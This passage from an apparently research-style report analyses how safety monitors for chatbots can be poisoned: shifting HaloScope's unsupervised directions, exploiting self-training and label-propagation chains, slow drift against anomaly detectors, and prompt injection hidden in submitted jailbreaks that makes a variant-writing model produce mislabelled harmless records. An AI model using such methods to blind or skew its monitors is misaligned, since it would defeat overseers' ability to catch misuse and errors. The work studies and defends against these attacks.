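A wrong direction also produces wrong labels. Suppose the threshold is a score of 9, or a distance of 3 from the centre. Without poison, the group labelled "hallucinated" contains all 100 hallucinations and two or three truthful answers. With the 25 poisoned answers, it contains those 25, two or three truthful answers, and usually no hallucinations. The final network would learn to flag answers that resemble the attacker's and to pass real hallucinations as truthful.

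The switch would be less clean in practice. In a random sample, the two axes would be slightly correlated by chance, so 25 poisoned answers would probably tilt the top direction but leave some of the signal intact. About ten more would complete the switch.

The last two rows of the table show a simple defence. If the developer limits the length of every point to about 5 by pulling in those further out, each poisoned answer adds only 25 to the sum, and the attacker needs 97 of them instead of 25. A tighter limit would help little, because it would also shrink the hallucinated points. Once all the distant points have the same length, the attacker needs almost as many poisoned answers as there are hallucinations in the training set. Any defence that plays down outliers has the same problem, because HaloScope depends on hallucinations being outliers too.

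Unlike the backdoors in the previous section, this attack weakens as honest data is added. In a million answers with the same proportions, the attacker would need about 24,000 poisoned answers at distance 10, or 96,000 with the limit on length. The attacker could instead place the poisoned answers further out. With ten times as much honest data, the same 25 answers would have to lie at distance 31 instead of 10. *Dimensionality reduction, regularization, and generalization in overparameterized regressions* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for a related method and points out that a check for outliers can easily catch such an attack.

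The company's selection of records could undo much of this dilution. If selection increased the share of poisoned answers 200-fold, as in the earlier example, about 120 of them in a log of a million would be enough to reach the 2.4% that the attacker needs.

### What experiments have shown

No published experiment appears to have poisoned HaloScope or any other hallucination detector that learns from unlabelled answers. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) classified attacks by the part of a system they target: pretraining, fine-tuning, multimodal models, learning from human feedback, and the documents a model retrieves. It had no category for monitors. The evidence on hallucination detectors therefore comes from a much older kind of detector and from experiments that changed the data for other reasons.

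In an older precedent, *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) poisoned a detector of attacks on computer networks. The detector was built on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the same kind of directions as HaloScope. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), moderate amounts of poisoned data substantially raised an attacker's chance of getting past the detector, while a version based on robust statistics was hardly affected. The network detector used its main directions to describe normal traffic and flagged whatever departed from them, so an attacker wanted a direction to look normal. An attacker on HaloScope would instead want a harmless direction to look suspicious, but both attacks work by changing which directions the detector finds.

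For language models, the closest evidence comes from *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), which studied methods that try to find what a model believes to be true without using labels. In one experiment, each method had to separate positive from negative film reviews using the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The methods did this well on ordinary prompts. When the researchers added one of two unrelated words, chosen at random, to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the level of chance. The method based on PCA sorted the prompts by the added word instead.

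To test whether that result depended on an absurd prompt, Farquhar and colleagues also tried inserting a fictional character's opinion of each review. The unsupervised methods then predicted the character's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. An instruction-tuned model showed a similarly clear effect only when the character repeated the opinion emphatically.

They also proved that one of the methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS), does not inherently favor truth over other features. CCS trains a probe on pairs of opposite answers to a question, rewarding it for being confident and for giving the two answers probabilities that add up to 1. A probe can meet both conditions perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the question, such as whether it mentions an animal. It would give the first answer a probability of 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent,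 and give the second answer the reverse. What CCS learns in practice depends on which feature stands out most in the activations.

These experiments show that a few words in a prompt can determine the main direction in a model's activations. However, the researchers altered every prompt, including those used for testing, while an attacker controls a small share of the training data and none of the other users' questions. The experiments therefore do not show that a user could do this to a detector.

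Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested which features are strong enough to reduce accuracy. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, and marked one solution in each pair at random. When the mark was a statement that some character agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense usually by less than 2. An attacker would therefore need a feature that the model represents strongly, and most surface quirks would be too weak.

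They also found the problem in text that nobody had altered. When the goal was to sort political statements by factual accuracy, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead. Ordinary logs may well cause the same problem, because they contain many strong differences unrelated to truth. An attacker could also strengthen one of these existing differences instead of creating a new one. The poisoned conversations would then look like ordinary traffic, and a check for outliers would find little.

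### What makes the attack harder

The attacker in the two-dimensional example can place points anywhere, whereas real users control activations only indirectly, through their prompts. Without access to the model's weights, a user cannot see where an answer's activations lie, how far out they are, or which direction currently ranks first. Attackers could practise on an open-weight model, but its activations may be arranged differently from the target model's.

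The model's design may also limit how far out a point can lie. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) notes that the last normalisation step in current models gives activations similar lengths, although their directions vary. A detector that reads activations after this step already has something like the length limit in the example. HaloScope usually works best on middle layers, before that step, so a developer would have to add the limit.

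Using several directions gives more protection against missed hallucinations. If the detector in the example uses both axes, their weights are nearly equal after the attack (59 and 58). The average hallucinated answer scores 758, against 59 for the average truthful one, because axis 1 still counts toward the score. In a space with more dimensions, the attacker would have to push axis 1 out of the top *k*, which takes 25 poisoned answers for each direction. With *k* = 5, that is 125 answers, or 11% of the training set.

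Using several directions gives less protection against false alarms. A truthful but unusual answer might lie at 0 on axis 1 and 5 on axis 2. Before the attack, a detector that uses both axes gives this answer a score of 395, well below the 745 of an average hallucination. The 25 poisoned answers nearly double the weight of axis 2, which raises the answer's score to 740. If axis 2 reflected a rare language or a specialist subject, the detector would begin to flag truthful answers given to people who use that language or ask about that subject.

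Labelled validation data could expose the failure and might repair it. In the example with one direction, the AUROC falls from almost 100% to 50%, which even 100 labelled answers would reveal. Du and colleagues used their validation pairs to choose *k*, so a developer who followed them would probably see that two directions work better than one and recover most of the signal. But 100 ordinary answers may contain nothing in the rare language, in which case the false alarms there would go unnoticed. As with any audit set, the validation answers must also come from a source the attacker cannot tamper with.

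Canavan and colleagues warn that unsupervised methods can fail without anyone noticing, because people most want to use them where no true labels exist. This is less of a problem for hallucination detection, because fact-checkers can look up many answers. A developer who trains a detector without labels can still pay for enough labels to test it.

A company could also prevent users from influencing the directions by computing them from answers to questions it had chosen itself, and using the logs only to train the final network. A test by Du and colleagues suggests this defence. To see how well the method copes with a change of subject, they took the directions from answers to TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and used them to label the answers to TruthfulQA. The AUROC was 76.26%, only about 2 points lower than with directions from TruthfulQA itself. Poisoned answers in the logs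 could still mislead the final network if they landed on the wrong side of the threshold, but they could no longer change the labels of other answers.

### How newer detectors get their labels

Researchers have since moved away from HaloScope's approach, mostly to improve accuracy. Park and colleagues, who include two of HaloScope's three creators, start with a small set of labelled answers (32 for TruthfulQA). They train a vector that separates truthful and hallucinated answers into two clusters when added to the model's activations at one of its earlier layers. They then assign each unlabelled answer to a cluster, keeping the overall share of hallucinations the same as in the labelled set. Finally, they retrain on the labelled answers plus the 128 unlabelled ones with the most certain assignments.

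With Llama 3.1 8B, this method reached an AUROC of 84.2% on TruthfulQA, against 85.5% when all the training answers had labels. HaloScope reached 70.6% on the same model.

The attack in the example would have much less effect on this design because the labelled answers establish what the detector should detect before any unlabelled data is added, and the method scales every point to the same length. But 128 of the final 160 training examples (80%) come from the unlabelled pool, so an attacker would aim for answers that the method labels wrongly with high certainty. Even without an attack, about 5% of the 128 chosen labels were wrong on TruthfulQA and about 11% on TriviaQA. The detector still worked despite these errors, but they were presumably scattered over many subjects, and an attacker would concentrate them on one.

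Park and colleagues' detector scored 80.9% on TruthfulQA when trained on the labelled answers alone, and adding the unlabelled answers raised the score by 3.3 points. On the other three datasets, the gain was between 3 and 5 points. A company worried about poisoning could give up that gain and train only on answers that people had checked.

Other designs take their labels from a language model. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) asks a model to reason about whether a statement is correct, then uses the model's uncertainty in place of a label. A user who wanted to corrupt these labels would have to find false statements that the model confidently accepts, and could start with popular misconceptions. *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025) criticises HaloScope for needing unlabelled data similar to the data it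 will be used on, and instead prompts a language model to produce more varied examples of hallucination. If the developer also chooses the questions, users cannot add examples to that training set.

Two detectors use reference material to label answers automatically. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) compares a model's answers with the passages and correct answers in a public reading-comprehension dataset. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) trains on questions published between January 2024 and December 2025 by RealTime QA, a platform that keeps adding new ones. A second language model compares each answer with reference evidence and marks the words that the evidence does not support. The detector can therefore keep up with new events, which is part of the appeal of user logs, without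 using any user conversations. Poisoning it would require influencing the questions, the evidence or the second model's labelling, which is harder than opening a chatbot account to submit poisoned conversations.

These sources of training data are safer, but a detector trained on them may not work on a company's real traffic. *Circe* (2026) tested two existing detectors, one trained on prewritten answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on labels built automatically from Wikipedia. On answers that Llama 3 8B had written to questions from four benchmarks, their AUROC ranged from 46% to 58%, close to chance. The first detector failed even on TruthfulQA questions when Llama wrote the answers. *Circe* proposes a method that outperformed both detectors on all four benchmarks. The method needs no training, so an attacker would have no training data to poison.

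A company that still wants a trained detector may not need many labels. In experiments on TruthfulQA, *PARALLAX* (2026) found that two kinds of supervised probe came close to their best performance with 250 labelled answers. People can check that many by hand. If the company drew the 250 at random from its own traffic, the training data would resemble what users ask. An attacker could still submit questions but could not influence the labels. A varied product would probably need several such sets, since 250 answers about trivia provide little information about errors in legal or medical advice.

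## What happens when a misuse detector retrains on its own labels?

A few hundred hand-checked answers may be enough for a hallucination detector, but a misuse detector needs new labels whenever attackers change their methods. Self-training supplies these without human work by treating the detector's own labels as correct. But if the detector misses a harmful conversation, that conversation enters the training data labeled as harmless, which makes the next detector more likely to miss others like it.

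### Self-training when nobody attacks it

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested self-training on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from real users in the WildChat collection. Most of the jailbreaks simulate what people might have sent. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks from JailbreakChat, a website where users shared and rated them, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes. This gave 3,000 prompts based on only 76 templates. The other 900 or so came from forums and prompt-sharing sites.

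The detector was a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the first month of correctly labelled data. Piet and colleagues measured its false negative rate at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. Without retraining, that rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. They also retrained the detector every week on all the data so far, using the previous week's detector to label the new prompts. With this self-training, the false negative rate averaged 0.3% over the whole period, compared with about 4% without retraining. Retraining on correct labels also gave an average of 0.3%.

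Piet and colleagues attribute this to the slow pace of change. The detector was still confident about most new jailbreaks when they arrived, so it labelled nearly all of them correctly. The dataset probably helped too. Each of the 76 templates appears about 40 times on average, so the detector could usually train on early copies before classifying later ones.

The study assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it. The people who shared these jailbreaks wanted to fool a chatbot and had no reason to send prompts that would mislead a detector's next round of training. The 0.3% figure therefore measures how well self-training keeps up with ordinary drift, and an attacker who targeted the retraining could do much more damage.

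Self-training worked poorly in several variants of the experiment even without such an attacker. The next table gives false negative rates at a looser threshold, which flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

| Variant | No retraining | Weekly, own labels | Weekly, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main design | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial labels instead of a month | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
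| Retraining on the most uncertain half of the data | 2.0% | 2.2% | Not reported |
| Retraining on the most uncertain tenth | 2.0% | 3.2% | Not reported |
| Smaller language model | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Frozen language model with a trained output layer | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

Piet and colleagues ran most of these variants only once, and repeated runs of the unretrained detector varied by about two percentage points. The table therefore can't establish that self-training made any variant worse than the unretrained detector. But the last two rows show a wide gap between the results with the detector's own labels and those with correct labels.

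The frozen model is most relevant to companies that use activation probes because its output layer, like a probe, is a small classifier that reads the activations of an unchanged language model. The frozen model learned the new jailbreaks almost perfectly from correct labels but did not improve when retrained on its own labels. Retraining only on uncertain prompts, which developers often prefer, also did badly.

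A malware detector that retrains on its own labels can poison itself without an attacker. Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues found this in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection* (2021), when they re-examined a self-updating detector called DroidEvolver. Once they had removed biases from the original evaluation, its performance fell rapidly as the model poisoned itself. They still consider self-labelling promising if the updates use only high-quality labels. *ADAPT* (2025) follows this advice with a method that accounts for drift when assigning labels, tested on five malware datasets. It is less clear whether such safeguards hold against a deliberate attacker. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) notes that researchers have studied drift and attacks at length, but mostly separately.

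### How one wrong guess leads to the next

An attacker cannot choose the labels in self-training, but *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) showed with image classifiers that the attacker may still be able to mislead it. Semi-supervised learning starts from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The model guesses labels for the unlabelled examples and learns from its guesses, so it is a form of self-training within a single training run.

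In a toy example of how a guess can spread, conversations lie on a line from 0 (plainly harmless) to 10 (plainly harmful), with one correctly labelled conversation at each end. The training method repeatedly finds the unlabelled conversation closest to a labelled one, gives it that neighbour's label, and then treats it as labelled too. If the only unlabelled conversation is at 8, it gets the label "harmful" because it is closer to 10 than to 0.

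Now an attacker adds seven conversations, at 1 through 7. The detector copies the label "harmless" from the conversation at 0 to the one at 1, then from 1 to 2, and so on until it reaches the conversation at 8. The attacker never sets any of these labels, and each guess is reasonable given the one before.

Carlini built such chains from images to make a model give one chosen image a chosen wrong label. Poisoning 0.1% of the unlabelled images succeeded in 67% of trials, averaged over three datasets and three training methods, and poisoning 0.5% succeeded in 91%. The models' overall accuracy did not fall. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small pictures, 0.1% is about 50 images. Comparable attacks on labelled data, in which every poisoned image carries a correct label, need to poison about 1%.

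More accurate training methods were easier to poison, probably because they learn more from the unlabelled data. Adding correct labels made some methods harder to poison but not others. When Carlini raised the number of labelled CIFAR-10 images from 40 to 4,000, the attack on one method succeeded in one of eight trials instead of five, while the attack on another still succeeded in seven of eight.

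Two further experiments more closely resemble a monitor that retrains on logs. In the first, the attacker knew none of the labelled training images, whereas in the main tests the attacker knew at least one. With 1% of the unlabelled data poisoned, about half the attacks produced the chosen label, and the rest produced a different wrong label. In the second, Carlini started with a model trained on half the data and poisoned only the new half, much as an attacker would poison the next batch of logs. That attack worked in eight of ten trials at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, but it required access to the model's weights, which a chatbot user would not normally have.

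The attack changes the label of one image, but someone who wants to misuse a chatbot would rather have a whole class of requests pass. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Connor and Emanuele, 2022) extended the idea to backdoors planted through unlabelled data, with average success rates as high as 96.9%.

No one appears to have published a test of such a chain on text, so its use against a misuse detector is an inference. A chain would be harder to build from conversations than from images, because images can be blended smoothly, while each conversation would have to be readable text. The attacker also could not see how close together the detector placed the conversations. Piet and colleagues' detector labels each prompt only once, so a chain could not spread within one training run as it does in Carlini's experiments. It would need several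 weekly retrainings to spread, and the attacker would have to keep sending new conversations. Starting a chain would be easy, though, because almost any training set contains plainly harmless conversations.

### Watching how labels change during training

Carlini also proposes a defence that looks for the chain of poisoned examples. After each pass through the data, the developer records the model's prediction for every unlabelled example. The prediction for an ordinary example depends on many others at once, so no single neighbour explains its changes. The prediction for a poisoned example depends mostly on the other poisoned ones, so when the prediction for one link changes, the prediction for the next changes in the same way one pass later.

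The defence scores each example by how closely it follows its five most influential neighbours, and a low score means a close match. In a typical run, clean images scored about 0.02 on average, and every poisoned image scored below 0.0002. Removing the low-scoring images and training again stopped the attack but doubled the training time. When an attack had failed to change its target, the defence still found all the poisoned images but also removed 0.1% of the clean ones.

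The filter could raise many more false alarms on conversation logs than on images. The clean images that came closest to removal were near-duplicates, which naturally influence one another. Chatbot users often paste the same prompts, and a popular jailbreak may appear in thousands of slightly different copies, so the filter could remove the examples that a misuse detector most needs. A developer would have to treat known copies as one example before computing the scores, or have people read the flagged group before deleting it. Carlini expects later attacks to defeat the defence in any case.

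If a detector labels each record once a week, the developer could compare scores across weekly versions instead of across training passes. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a few dozen weekly scores would contain less information than scores from the hundreds of passes in a training run.

### Attacks that move slowly

Self-training works best when the data changes gradually, and an attacker can imitate gradual change. Security researchers studied this problem in anomaly detectors, which learn what normal data looks like and flag whatever differs from it.

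In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested the type of network attack detector that their later *Antidote* paper set out to defend. When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. When the attacker increased traffic along the targeted route by an average of 10% during a single week of training, it missed 24%. In a slower version, the attacker raised traffic by only 5% from week to week, and after three weeks the attack had a 50% chance of going undetected. Each time the detector retrained, it learned to treat slightly unusual traffic as normal, so the next increase also looked small.

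*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how much data such an attack needs. The detector in the paper averages *n* normal points to find a centre and accepts any new point within a distance *r* of it. Only accepted points update the centre. The attacker wants the detector to accept a target point outside this radius, so they keep sending points just inside the edge, in the direction of the target, to pull the centre toward it.

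Suppose first that the attacker sends every new point and the detector keeps all its old ones. Adding one point at distance *r* to a set of *n* moves the average by *r*/(*n* + 1). The next point moves it by *r*/(*n* + 2), because the set has grown, and so on. After *i* points, the centre has moved by

$$D=\sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{r}{n+k}\approx r\ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

Setting *D* = 3*r* gives *i* ≈ *n*(*e*³ − 1), or about 19*n*. An attacker would therefore need about 19,000 poisoned points against a detector built on 1,000 points.

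If the detector instead keeps only *n* points, and each new point replaces an average old one, the set no longer grows. Every poisoned point then moves the centre by the full *r*/*n*, so the attacker needs only 3*n* points to move it by 3*r*. As the distance increases, the number of points needed rises much faster for a growing set than for a fixed-size one.

| Distance the centre must move | Poisoned points if all old points stay | Poisoned points if each displaces an old one |
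|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1.7*n* | *n* |
| 3*r* | 19*n* | 3*n* |
| 5*r* | 147*n* | 5*n* |

Discarding old data lets a detector follow real changes in what people send, but it also makes it easier for attackers to shift the detector's judgments. Piet and colleagues retrained on all their earlier data, which seems safer, but they warn that the growing dataset may become too expensive over several years. A company that kept only recent months of data to save money would probably lose some protection against slow attacks.

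### Why honest traffic limits slow attacks

An attacker who sends every new point is an extreme case. Kloft and Laskov also analysed one who supplies a share ν of the new points, while honest users supply the rest. In a detector that keeps *n* points, a poisoned point pushes the centre forward by *r*/*n*. An honest point lies, on average, at the original centre, so it pulls the centre back by *D*/*n*, where *D* is the distance already moved. The two forces balance when ν*r* = (1 − ν)*D*, which gives the furthest the attacker can move the centre on average:

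$$D_{\max}=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\,r$$

With 5% of the points, the attacker can move the centre by at most about 0.05*r*, however long the attack lasts. Moving it by 3*r* would take 75% of the points.

Kloft and Laskov compared this limit with real web requests and 20 kinds of attack. The attacks lay close to the detector's boundary, so the attacker needed only 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. For one attack, the formula predicted a minimum of 15.2%, and in a simulation that attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

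The limit holds only while the detector keeps accepting honest points. If the centre moves far enough for the detector to reject some of them, the rejected points no longer pull the centre back, and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore suggest suspending updates whenever the false positive rate passes a set threshold. In their experiment, a threshold of 0.5% was workable, and an attacker who stayed below it gained little. The company would have to measure that rate on data that the attacker cannot influence.

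These results are fairly reassuring for a large chatbot. Even if the selection step raised an attacker's share of the retraining set to 2%, as in the earlier example, the shift would be at most 0.02*r* under the formula. There is also some evidence that more complex detectors resist slow poisoning. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found that neural network detectors retrained on new data as it arrived from industrial control systems were harder to poison than earlier work on other detectors had suggested.

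Unlike the centroid detector, a misuse detector has no single centre and can change its treatment of one subject without changing how it treats others. Both differences favour the attacker, because only honest records similar to the attacker's would counteract the shift. If an attacker sends 500 conversations about a narrow technical subject to a service with a million logged conversations, of which 500 honest ones concern the same subject, the attacker supplies 0.05% of the log but half of the relevant data. If the formula applied to that subject alone, the limit on the shift would be *r* instead of 0.0005*r*.

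Self-training also makes honest data less effective at correcting the detector. In the formula, an honest point always pulls the centre towards its original position, but in a self-trained detector, the current version labels honest users' conversations too. If it has begun to treat a harmful subject as harmless, it will label other people's harmful conversations on that subject as harmless, and training on those labels will reinforce the error.

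### When flags decide what people review

Few companies would let the detector assign every label. More likely, people would review the conversations it flags, and the developer would use their corrections in the next round of training. Reviewers would catch false alarms but not missed misuse, because they would not see the conversations the detector failed to flag.

In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations, the monitor flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 99 harmless ones. Reviewers read the 189 flagged conversations and correct the 99 false alarms. Nobody reads the 10 harmful conversations the monitor missed, so they go into the next training set labelled harmless. If the company estimated the monitor's false negative rate from the reviewed conversations alone, it would get 0% instead of 10%, because the monitor flagged every harmful conversation among them.

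Reviewers therefore teach the monitor to stop flagging certain harmless conversations but never to flag the harmful ones it missed, so each round of review pushes it toward flagging less. This helps an attacker who has opened a gap, because the missed conversations become further evidence that their subject is harmless. The same loop occurs without an attacker wherever a monitor has a blind spot.

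Reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations would break the loop, but misses are rare, so the sample has to be large. If the reviewers in the example read another 189 conversations, drawn at random from the 9,811 unflagged ones, they would have about an 18% chance of finding any of the 10 misses. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 2,500. A company with a lot of traffic can review that many, but a monitor's worst gap may involve only a handful of conversations in a million, which a sample of that size would probably miss.

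Malware analysts face the same shortage of reviewers. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe deployed detectors that periodically request labels for a small number of newly seen apps. *MORPH* (Alam et al., 2024) combines this with self-training. Experts label the samples on which the model's confidence is lowest, and the model labels the rest. This uses expert time well when the model's uncertainty is a good predictor of its errors. It is weaker against poisoning, because a successful attack makes the detector wrong with high confidence, and experts would not receive those errors to label.

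A second model can break the loop only if it receives conversations that the first one marked as harmless. At Reflection AI, the manual review described earlier covered passages that the probe had flagged but the labelling model had marked as harmless. That review could find the labelling model's mistakes, but not harm that both models had missed.

### A check that does not learn from the logs

Piet and colleagues designed a second method, active monitoring, to find jailbreaks that the self-trained detector misses. It tests whether a suspected jailbreak actually works, instead of comparing it with past examples. It starts with any prompt for which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the chatbot's reply as harmful. A language model then separates the jailbreak from the harmful request in the prompt. The system combines the jailbreak with ten other requests, each for a different type of harm,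 and sends them to a test model. If the replies contain at least five types of harm, the system counts the prompt as a jailbreak.

The method needs no training data, so an attacker cannot poison it by adding conversations to the logs. Piet and colleagues kept it separate from the self-trained detector. They considered using that detector to choose which prompts to test, but decided against it because the system would then skip any prompts the detector had missed.

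The self-trained detector was more accurate on the main dataset, where active monitoring flagged 1% of harmless prompts and caught 95.9% of jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply. Active monitoring did better on two families of computer-generated jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. Among those that produced harmful replies, it caught 51% of one family and 79% of the other, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%. Active monitoring also caught about 43% of the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector had missed in the main dataset. Most of the rest of these had not produced a harmful reply, so active monitoring never tested them.

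Piet and colleagues suggest that analysts could confirm the jailbreaks found this way and add them to the detector's training data. The detector would then have correct labels for some of the jailbreaks it had missed. Neither self-training nor a review of flagged conversations can supply those labels.

Active monitoring can detect only some effects of poisoning. It looks for reusable jailbreaks, so it would miss a harmful request that the chatbot answers without one. If an attacker taught the misuse detector to ignore a whole subject, active monitoring might find nothing to test. It also relies on the moderation tool, and if a company replaced that tool with a classifier trained on its own logs, the check would lose much of its independence.

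*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes testing whether a batch of incoming prompts differs statistically from a reference sample of harmless traffic. This could reveal a coordinated campaign even if each prompt looked innocent, although honest traffic would heavily dilute the attacker's prompts. The reference sample would have to stay fixed or come from a trusted source. If the company refreshed it from last month's logs, an attacker working slowly could shift it along with the detector.

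## What happens when a few reported attacks are multiplied into training data?

When analysts confirm a new jailbreak, they often have only a handful of examples, too few to train a monitor well. A company can retrain the monitor on hundreds of variants written by a language model. This gives the monitor correct labels for attacks it had missed, which self-training cannot do. But it also lets a single conversation from an outsider shape many training records, possibly without anyone reading them before training.

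### How Rapid Response works

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this method because new defences against jailbreaks kept failing, some within hours of release. They tried to block a whole family of attacks after seeing one or a few examples, instead of trying to build a monitor that nobody could get past.

The company first has to find a jailbreak that worked, for instance by checking the chatbot's replies afterwards. A language model then summarises how the jailbreak works and writes new ones in the same style, each with a different harmful goal. Developers label all these variants harmful, mix them with ordinary user prompts labelled harmless, and fine-tune the monitor on the mixture.

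Peng and colleagues tested several versions of the idea on six families of jailbreak. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote 1,000 variants for each family, and the best version used them to fine-tune Llama Guard 2, a text classifier from Meta. With one observed example per family, the retrained monitor cut the success rate of further attacks from those families by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of modified attacks that were not in its training data by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of ordinary queries rose only slightly.

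Much of the protection came from the variants. Attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12% of the time when the monitor trained on repeated copies of the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time when it trained on the full set of variants.

None of these tests included anyone trying to corrupt the retraining, though Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who learned about the method might find ways to exploit it.

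### Rapid Response at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4, describes writing variants of a new jailbreak as one way to strengthen the company's monitors. Anthropic aims to do this within "days to weeks" of discovering the jailbreak. It looks for jailbreaks by checking users' conversations after the fact, paying researchers who report them, and hiring firms to watch public forums and black markets. Ordinary users might be able to plant poisoned examples in their conversations, and anyone can post on a public forum. Some other sources are much harder to abuse, such as the US and UK government testers who found a jailbreak that Anthropic used to improve its safeguards.

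Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from people it had asked to attack its monitors. Anthropic split the prompts by date, trained a new monitor on variants of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. Attack success fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new monitor took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another one to two hours, though deployment could add days.

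The retraining also caused more false alarms without any attacker. On a set of advanced biology questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because the monitor had begun to block more general biology. Anthropic expected extra harmless biology examples to fix this. Such side effects could hide a weak poisoning attack, since a rise of a few percentage points after an update would look normal.

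The public version of the safeguards report is redacted and does not show which model writes the variants or whether anyone checks them for poison. So these documents show that Anthropic was using the method in 2025, but not how exposed its version was to poisoning.

### Poisoning with real jailbreaks

*Rapid Poison*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is the most direct test so far of whether outsiders could poison a safety monitor. In the paper, the attacker can only submit jailbreaks, and each one has to be a harmful request because the company would otherwise discard it. The attacker cannot change labels or add to the harmless data.

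The researchers got around these limits with prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that a model is only supposed to process. When a model was asked to write variants of a jailbreak containing hidden instructions, it could follow those instructions and produce harmless text, such as an ordinary exam question. The system then stored that text as harmful because the text was supposed to be a jailbreak variant.

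The company labels the submission correctly here, but harmless records are labelled harmful one step later. These mislabelled records change a monitor far more than correctly labelled harmful ones do, which is why the attack can cause so many false alarms.

A basic check that each submission was harmful would not have stopped the attack. A language model classified 97% of the poisoned submissions as harmful, compared with 90% of the ordinary jailbreaks. However, this check covered only the text, and a company that tried each jailbreak on a chatbot might reject more of the poisoned ones.

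The monitor in the main experiments was Llama Guard 4, a text classifier with 12 billion parameters. The training set had 6,000 records. Half were harmless prompts from WildChat, and half were variants of 900 jailbreaks, so each jailbreak produced three or four records. Google's Gemini models wrote the variants because GPT and Claude refused to. To poison 1% of the training set, the attacker needed to supply 18 of the 900 jailbreaks, or 2%. Those 18 would have produced between 54 and 72 poisoned records if every injection had worked, but they produced fewer in practice.

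The paper also describes one submission growing into hundreds of poisoned records. That did not happen in these experiments, but it could in the setting Peng and colleagues studied, where a single example led to 1,000 variants. If that example were poisoned and the injection worked every time, the attacker would control all the training data for that family of jailbreaks. A company is therefore most exposed when it has only one or two reports of a new attack, which is when it most needs the variants.

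The researchers did not vary the size of the training set, so it is unclear whether 54 to 72 poisoned records would do as much damage in a much larger one. That depends on whether the number of poisoned records or their share of the training set matters more.

### False alarms on chosen targets

The researchers presented the same questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, in different formats. Without poisoning, the monitor flagged almost none of them. At a 1% poisoning rate, it flagged nearly everything in the format that the attacker had chosen.

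| Attacker's target | False positive rate on the target | False positive rate on comparable text |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% | 0% to 23% in other formats |
| JSON, HTML or YAML (formats that software uses) | 100% for each | 0% to 8% in other formats |
| Plain text | 90.5% | 0% to 2% in other formats |
| One academic subject (average of five) | 77.8% | 4.7% on other subjects |

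The results were similar on GPQA, a question set the attacker had not used, so the monitor had learned to react to the format itself.

The results for subjects varied more. The monitor flagged 98% of professional law questions when the attack targeted that subject, but only 47% of high school biology questions when it targeted biology. An attack on econometrics also led the monitor to flag questions on related subjects, such as machine learning.

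The researchers could also target a product's name. After an attack aimed at ChatGPT, the monitor flagged 95% to 98% of harmless questions that mentioned ChatGPT. Across the experiments that targeted names, false alarms on questions about rival chatbots ranged from under 12% to 70%. These false alarms were more common when the planted text was cruder and when the researchers trained the monitor in smaller batches, a setting the attacker does not control.

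*Rapid Poison* also found that poisoned submissions can make a monitor miss harmful requests, with false negative rates as high as 96% at the same poisoning rate.

### Conflicting figures for general traffic

An attacker could try to cause false alarms on all kinds of harmless conversation instead of a narrow target. The paper gives two different results for this attack. According to its introduction, poisoning 1% of the training set produced a false positive rate of up to 88% on a broad range of harmless prompts. In the results section, the rate is 39% to 50% across four collections of prompts, with 5% of the training set poisoned. Without poisoning, the same monitor's rate was 0.8% to 3.2%.

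More poison would normally cause more false alarms, so the two results are hard to reconcile. An earlier workshop version of the paper has the same mismatch. The lower range is safer to rely on because the paper ties it to a specific poisoning rate and named collections of prompts.

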